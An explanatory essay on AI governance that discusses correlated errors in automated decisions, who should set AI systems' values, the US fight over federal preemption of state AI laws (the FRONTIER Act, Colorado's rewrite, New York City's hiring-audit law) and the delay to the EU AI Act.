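Credit falls between jobs and benefits. Hedden and Raghavan treat the amount of lending as roughly fixed, since lenders have limited money and a homeowner usually can't take out two mortgages on one house. If a bank has a fixed sum to lend, the money it denies one borrower goes to another. But if it approves everyone above a cut-off and raises more money when demand grows, a wrongful refusal doesn't help any other borrower. In that case, several banks that share an error could leave more people without any loan.

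Police checks have no fixed number of passes. If a charity accepts every volunteer with a clean record, a faulty check that rejects an innocent person doesn't open a place for anyone else. If all charities use the same check, none of them will accept him.

Variety is less attractive when a single false match is enough to harm someone. Suppose police in ten cities scan faces, and each system wrongly flags 1% of people. If the cities share a system that always makes the same mistakes, police stop 1% of the people who visit all ten, and stop them in every city. If the systems make independent mistakes, police stop about 9.6% of these travellers at least once, but very few of them more than once. The total number of stops is the same in both cases. Hedden and Raghavan leave criminal justice and medicine to future research.

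### Who should choose an AI system's values?

A benefit checker can follow a statute, but no statute covers how an AI assistant should answer a teenager who is thinking of leaving her parents' religion. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue that no central developer should settle such questions for everyone. They use "positive alignment" to mean building AI that is safe and also actively helps people live good lives. Several of them work at leading AI companies, though the paper doesn't represent their employers' views.

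Laukkonen and colleagues argue that reasonable communities have different ideas of a good life and don't reliably come to agree over time. A good life also depends on local and personal knowledge that a developer doesn't have, which is close to Hayek's argument about economic planning. No one can write down in advance what people will value in every future situation, yet a small number of scientists currently make many of the choices about values. If a developer builds one set of values into a model, every product based on that model inherits them, which the paper calls a "values chokepoint". Laukkonen and colleagues accept that a central authority might manage harm prevention, but think its attempt to define a good life would end in paternalism or authoritarian rule.

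One proposal is to separate a model's abilities from its values. A community could train a small model on its own views and connect it to a large general one. An online forum could set up a council to decide how strict its assistant should be, and parents could buy a homeschooling package from an educational charity. Groups could also break away by copying a set of values and changing it.

The Collective Intelligence Project, working with Anthropic, asked roughly 1,000 people to help write principles for a language model. The resulting model showed less bias on several social measures and did equally well on standard tests. This is evidence that members of the public can write principles a developer can use. But the participants produced one set of values for one model, so the project doesn't show how multiple communities would each manage their own.

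The main objection is that a local majority can impose unjust values. A town might vote for a school assistant that discourages girls from studying engineering. Laukkonen and colleagues recognise that some traditions put collective stability or ideological purity ahead of individual freedom. They would base AI systems on values that support, or at least allow, liberty and pluralism. Somebody would have to choose and enforce these values, which would bring back a central authority with a narrower role.

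A central authority won't necessarily protect minorities better. Laukkonen and colleagues cite China, where the law requires generative AI to follow "core socialist values" set by the Communist Party. Local control also depends on political conditions. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) propose dividing power over AI among many institutions, but say their proposals rely on the institutions of liberal democracies.

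The freedom to leave also protects some people better than others. An adult can quit a forum if she dislikes its assistant, but a child can't return the homeschooling package her parents bought. The girls in the town with the biased assistant can't easily change schools either. Comparing towns might reveal that the girls' assistant gives different advice, but the majority could reply that it voted for this. To change the advice, the girls would need a right that the town can't vote away and someone outside the town who can enforce it.

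## Should states or the nation set the rules for AI?

In the United States, a right that a town can't vote away has to come from state or federal law. Since 2025, state and federal politicians have been fighting over who may write such laws for AI. Their dispute is about preemption, which is when national law displaces state or local law.

A law can contain mistakes, just as a benefit checker can. It may fail to prevent the harm it was written for, or cost far more than legislators expected. If states legislate separately, they can serve as the laboratories Brandeis described. Researchers can compare a state that has a rule with one that doesn't, as Wu and Meyer compared Indiana's counties, and a state legislature can repeal a bad law without waiting for Congress. But the comparison only works if the laws differ, take effect and are enforced, and if one state's law doesn't change the product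 that every other state gets.

### Building a model and using it

A rule about using AI has most of its effects in the place that adopts it. If one state requires a caseworker to read each file before refusing a claim, agencies in other states can carry on as before. Rules about developing a model are more likely to affect other states, because a developer usually trains one model for the whole country. If one state orders the developer to remove certain records from the training data, people in all fifty states get the changed model.

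In a hypothetical example, a vendor sells one hiring tool nationwide, and a state with a tenth of its customers requires an extra safeguard. Adding the safeguard to the national product costs $3 million a year, while running a separate version for that state costs $5 million. If the vendor earns $20 million a year in the state, it will add the safeguard everywhere, and the state's rule will in effect apply nationwide. If the vendor earns only $2 million there, it will stop selling the tool in that state.

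Supporters of preemption object to this kind of spillover. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* warns that a few states could set national standards in practice. People in other states never voted for those standards, though they may benefit from them.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, argued in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that AI risks "don't stop at state lines". If a powerful model helps someone in Ohio attack a power grid, people in Indiana may lose their electricity, and Ohio's legislature has little reason to take them into account. This is a good argument for national rules on developing models, but a much weaker one for national rules on how a county uses a benefit checker. The Carnegie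 Endowment similarly suggested in 2025 that Congress start with national security risks and that preempting all state AI laws was probably unnecessary for now.

Some rules affect both how AI is developed and how it is used locally. A California law requires AI companies to publish summaries of their training data. The law applies to developers, but before buying a model, a city could use the summary to judge whether the data resemble its own population.

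### Ceilings, floors and conflicts

National law can displace state law to different degrees. Suppose a national law gives developers 15 days to report a serious fault. The state of North requires a report within five days, South allows 30, and West forbids any disclosure for the first 30 days while its officials investigate.

| Type of national law | North (within 5 days) | South (within 30 days) | West (no disclosure for 30 days) |
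|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | Displaced, so 15 days applies | Displaced, so 15 days applies | Displaced, so 15 days applies |
| Floor | Survives | Displaced, so 15 days applies | Displaced, so 15 days applies |
| Conflict preemption | Survives | Survives, but developers must still report within 15 days | Displaced, because nobody can obey both laws |

A federal ceiling stops states from adding duties. As introduced in July 2026, Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act would impose a ceiling in three areas of AI safety. A federal floor sets a national minimum standard but leaves stricter state laws in force. In November, Trahan proposed turning the bill into a floor. Conflict preemption overrides state law only where it conflicts with federal law. Senator Marsha Blackburn's March 2026 draft takes this approach, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*.

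Floors and conflict preemption both leave some questions for judges to decide. If a state demands faster reports but only from the largest developers, a court may have to decide whether the state law is more protective than the national one. Courts can also find a conflict when a company could obey both laws but the state law obstructs the national law's purpose.

### From a moratorium to a floor

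The American proposals have become narrower over time.

| Date | Step | What it would do to state AI laws | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Moratorium in a budget bill | Block most of them for ten years | Removed by the Senate, 99 to 1, on 1 July 2025 |
| 11 December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | Challenge them in court and withhold some broadband money | In force, but disputed |
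| 20 March 2026 | White House legislative framework | Replace them with a "minimally burdensome national standard" | Congress hasn't enacted it |
| 4 June 2026 | Draft Great American AI Act | Freeze state rules on development for three years | Superseded by the FRONTIER Act |
| 23 July 2026 | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Bar new duties on developers in three areas | Under revision |
| 19 November 2026 | Trahan's proposed revision | Let more protective state laws stand | Summary published, but no full text |

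The moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws without putting a federal law in their place. Senator Ted Cruz later revised it to tie enforcement to federal broadband funds. The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal research group that opposed the measure, argued that the revision still amounted to a blanket ban. By its reading, states stood to lose access to $500 million in new money and probably to the whole $42.5 billion programme.

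President Trump then tried to get a similar result without Congress by issuing an executive order. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that the order directed federal agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state laws. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, responded that "an executive order can't block states". In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement that would treat a law like Colorado's as preempted to the extent that it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law.

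Congress has that authority, and the June draft would have used it to combine a freeze on state rules with new federal duties for developers. Charlie Bullock, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for the safety of the most powerful models, but judged that its sweeping preemption made it harmful on balance as written (Bullock 2026, *Congress Should Do Something*).

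### What the FRONTIER Act would displace

The bill that followed is narrower. Section 9 of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers manage those risks, and incident reporting. States could still regulate the use of AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases. The fifty benefit agencies could therefore still require test results from a vendor before signing a contract.

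In return, developers would have national duties. Companies that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations would have some duties, and companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years would have more, including publishing a safety framework and having an independent audit every year. States could no longer write these rules, but their attorneys general could request the reports and sue companies that break the rules.

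The wording doesn't define "new". The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, California's safety law for frontier developers, as a target, along with laws from New York and Illinois. SB 53 might have seemed exempt because it took effect in January 2026.

The incident-reporting clause is also broader than its title, which refers to frontier AI. The text covers safety or security incidents involving "an AI model", and its definition of a developer includes a company that trains a model for its own use. Read literally, the clause could stop a state from requiring a small hiring-software company to report safety failures, even though the federal reporting duty applies only to frontier developers. Neither government would then receive those reports. A court might read the clause more narrowly because of its title, but clearer drafting would avoid the question.

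The national rules would be easier to loosen than to tighten. The official in charge would have to review the requirements for safety frameworks every year. That official could raise the thresholds for computing power and spending, which would exempt more developers, but the bill gives no power to lower them. If a model below the threshold turned out to be dangerous, Congress would have to amend the law to cover it, and until then states couldn't make their own rules in the three areas.

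Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, criticised the bill because its preemption never expires. The June draft was broader but would have lapsed after three years unless Congress renewed it. An expiry date forces legislators to reconsider a law, which is useful when nobody yet knows how well it works.

### The states' case

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah and a former Google salesman, has defended state authority against a White House controlled by his own party. His bill, HB 286, would have required large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents to a state office within 15 days. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).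 The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate.

Fiefia told a panel in Washington on 1 December that the states "are laboratories of democracy" and can give Congress examples to build on. He accepted that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but wanted states to keep authority over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. He also objected to a three-year freeze on state laws, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

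EPIC emphasizes protection more than experimentation. Its director, Alan Butler, told the same panel that Congress should find the strongest protections that states have adopted and match them in national law. Ordinary conflict preemption could then settle any direct clashes between state and national law. But matching the strictest state law on every point could also spread that state's mistakes nationwide, so Congress would need some evidence that the laws it copied worked.

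Other defenders of state law point out that the alternative may be no law at all. *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*, an essay on the New York State Senate's site, argues that because there is almost no lasting federal AI law, the country isn't really choosing between a patchwork of state laws and a coherent federal one. This was a strong reply to the moratorium, but it is weaker against the FRONTIER Act, which contains real federal duties.

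### The case for one national rulebook

The White House and technology companies argue that different state laws slow the industry down. Matt Schruers heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive. He told the December panel that "Preemption for its own sake is not really an objective" and that what matters is a harmonised national approach.

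His best example was that some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages, while others restrict the personal information that companies may collect or keep to do so. States might also define AI products differently. He argued that the burden is heaviest for small businesses, some of which may withdraw from states where compliance is too difficult.

The FRONTIER Act would do little to reduce that burden, though. It would mainly displace state laws for developers of the most powerful models, and would leave states free to regulate the businesses that use those models. A small company selling an AI service in thirty states would still have to check thirty sets of privacy and consumer laws.

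CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), by its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035.

The first is $39 billion in cheaper contracts. Wagener expects the government to spend $1.3 trillion on professional services over ten years. He takes a 15% productivity gain for workers who use AI from CCIA's own research, and supposes that uniform rules would raise adoption by 20%:

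$1.3 trillion × 0.15 × 0.20 = $39 billion

The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue. Wagener starts with a Penn Wharton projection that AI will raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035, which would be $659 billion that year. The federal government usually collects about 17.3% of GDP, so it would receive $114 billion of that. He does the same calculation for earlier years and adds up the results.

But he credits preemption with the entire gain. His table compares a baseline without the AI gain with "GDP With Federal Preemption", as if AI would add nothing to the economy if states kept their laws. If preemption added 20% to the projected gain, matching the assumption he uses for contracts, the extra tax would be about $112 billion and the total about $151 billion. If it raised adoption by only 5%, the total would be about $38 billion. Neither figure is a better forecast, since nobody has measured how much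 state laws slow adoption, but they show how heavily the result depends on one assumption.

A separate CCIA analysis by Wagener put the savings at up to $269 billion over a decade, less than half the $600 billion estimate. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) also points out that the $600 billion estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The estimate leaves out any harm that state laws might prevent.

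Wagener cites 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, 131 of them enacted, as evidence of fragmentation. Companies have a lot of law to read, but the count doesn't show how many of these laws conflict. A company can easily obey one state's law on deepfakes and another's on workplace surveillance.

### Races to laxer and stricter rules

States may also influence each other's laws by competing for business. Suppose two states each gain 2 from having a strict safety law, and an AI company's business is worth 6 to the state that hosts it. The company will move to the state with the laxer law, or split its business evenly if the laws are the same. If both states are strict, each gets 5 (2 + 3). If only one relaxes its law, it gets 6 and the other gets 2. If both relax, each gets 3. Each state does better by relaxing its law whatever the other does, so both end up with 3 instead of 5. A national floor would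 prevent this by keeping both states from relaxing their laws.

A race to the bottom between states depends on companies being able to escape a law by moving. A company can escape a state's taxes that way, and perhaps its rules on data centres. But if a safety law covers every model sold in the state, a developer can't escape it by moving its offices to Texas.

Competition can also make rules too strict. If the vendor in the earlier example spreads the $3 million cost of the safeguard over all its customers, those in the state that demanded it pay only $300,000. The state would gain by requiring a safeguard worth $500,000 to its residents, even if it were worth nothing to others. A national floor wouldn't help, because it would leave the strict law in place. A ceiling would help, but it would also prevent states from adopting safeguards that are worth their cost.

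State actions don't fit neatly into either a race to the bottom or a race to the top. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 although the trade group CCIA had asked him to veto it. Utah's bill failed after pressure from the federal government, not from a rival state. Colorado passed one of the country's strictest AI laws and then weakened it.

### Colorado's rewrite

Colorado's 2024 AI Act covered systems that help make important decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a loan or a public service. It required developers and the organisations using their systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Those organisations also had to assess the system's effects and give people a way to appeal. A state agency using such a system to check benefit claims would have had to look for some of the errors that Michigan missed.

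Colorado's law never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 despite worrying about the burden on the industry, and asked legislators to improve it before it started. In August 2025 they tried to agree on a rewrite, with technology companies and consumer groups lobbying on opposite sides, but only postponed the start from February to June 2026. Executive Order 14365 then singled out the law for criticism. Elon Musk's company xAI and the federal Justice Department both sued.

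On 14 May 2026, Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices. EPIC said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). No court had ruled on the suits by then.

Objections to the cost came first and were already on record when Polis signed the original law. Lobbying kept the issue open, and the lawsuits and the threat to federal funds gave legislators another reason to act before June. No judge ordered the change, and there was no evidence about how the old law worked that could have prompted it. The order of events suggests that expected cost started the process, but it doesn't show whether Colorado would have changed the law as much without the lobbying or the lawsuits.

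Colorado showed that a state can change its AI law quickly. The change took two years, and no other state had to agree. But other states can learn from the original law only that it was hard to defend politically, not whether mandatory testing reduces discrimination or what it costs.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, and must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. Fines are at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones.

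In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues tested compliance by having 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13.

Those numbers look terrible, but we can't tell from them how many employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether their tools do. The students couldn't tell whether an employer with no published audit had no such tool, had decided its tool didn't count, or was ignoring the law. An employer whose audit shows a large gap between groups also has an obvious reason to decide the law doesn't apply to it.

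A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found that the city agency responsible for enforcement relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. The agency reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and three-quarters of the calls didn't reach the right place.

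It isn't surprising that complaints were rare. A rejected applicant usually doesn't know that software scored her, and if the employer never posted the notice, she has no way to find out.

Still, the city's experiment produced more useful information than Colorado's. Other legislatures can see two faults in the city's law. Employers decide whether it covers them, and inspectors wait for complaints. Legislatures could require every large employer to declare whether it uses a hiring tool, which would at least make it a violation to say nothing. It also took people outside the city government to find the faults. A city may not be the best judge of how well it enforces its own rule, and here a state official was able to check.

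### One regulation for Europe

The European Union chose a single law, the AI Act, which applies directly in all 27 member states. National governments generally can't add their own requirements on the matters it covers, although they can adopt rules that protect workers better. The Act divides enforcement roughly by whether AI is being developed or used. The European Commission supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants or deciding who gets public benefits.

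Shared enforcement gives people in each country an authority nearby, but the authorities will differ in money and skill, as small and large American hospitals do. A government that can't relax a uniform law could still try to attract AI companies by understaffing its regulator, and countries could end up competing to enforce the law less strictly.

The Act's main duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The technical standards that companies would use to show compliance weren't ready, and several countries had been late to appoint their authorities. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline. It moved the duties to 2 December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery, the National Law Review reported that month.

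Europe changed its timetable with one amendment, so if the original deadline was a mistake, the amendment corrected it for everyone at once. American states with the same problem would each have had to pass their own amendment, and a company selling in all of them would have had to follow every vote.

If the delay was a mistake, it affects every member state. If a faulty benefit checker refuses someone in 2027, that person will lack the Act's protections for high-risk systems in both Lisbon and Helsinki. The Union could have let countries that were ready begin early, which would have created a comparison group but also the differences between markets that the law was meant to remove.

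American legislators could try to keep both state and national rules. Hung (2026) discusses combining federal baselines with waivers that let a state depart from a national rule. If Congress made each waiver temporary and required the state to publish its results, other states could review the evidence before copying its approach.

That kind of bargain is some way off. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and the FRONTIER Act lapses when the current Congress ends in January, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't signed on to her changes. Fiefia and Butler told the December panel they didn't expect a comprehensive law within a year. Meanwhile, states will keep passing their own laws. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a think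 tank, warned in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026) that "the longer you wait, the harder it gets to do preemption".
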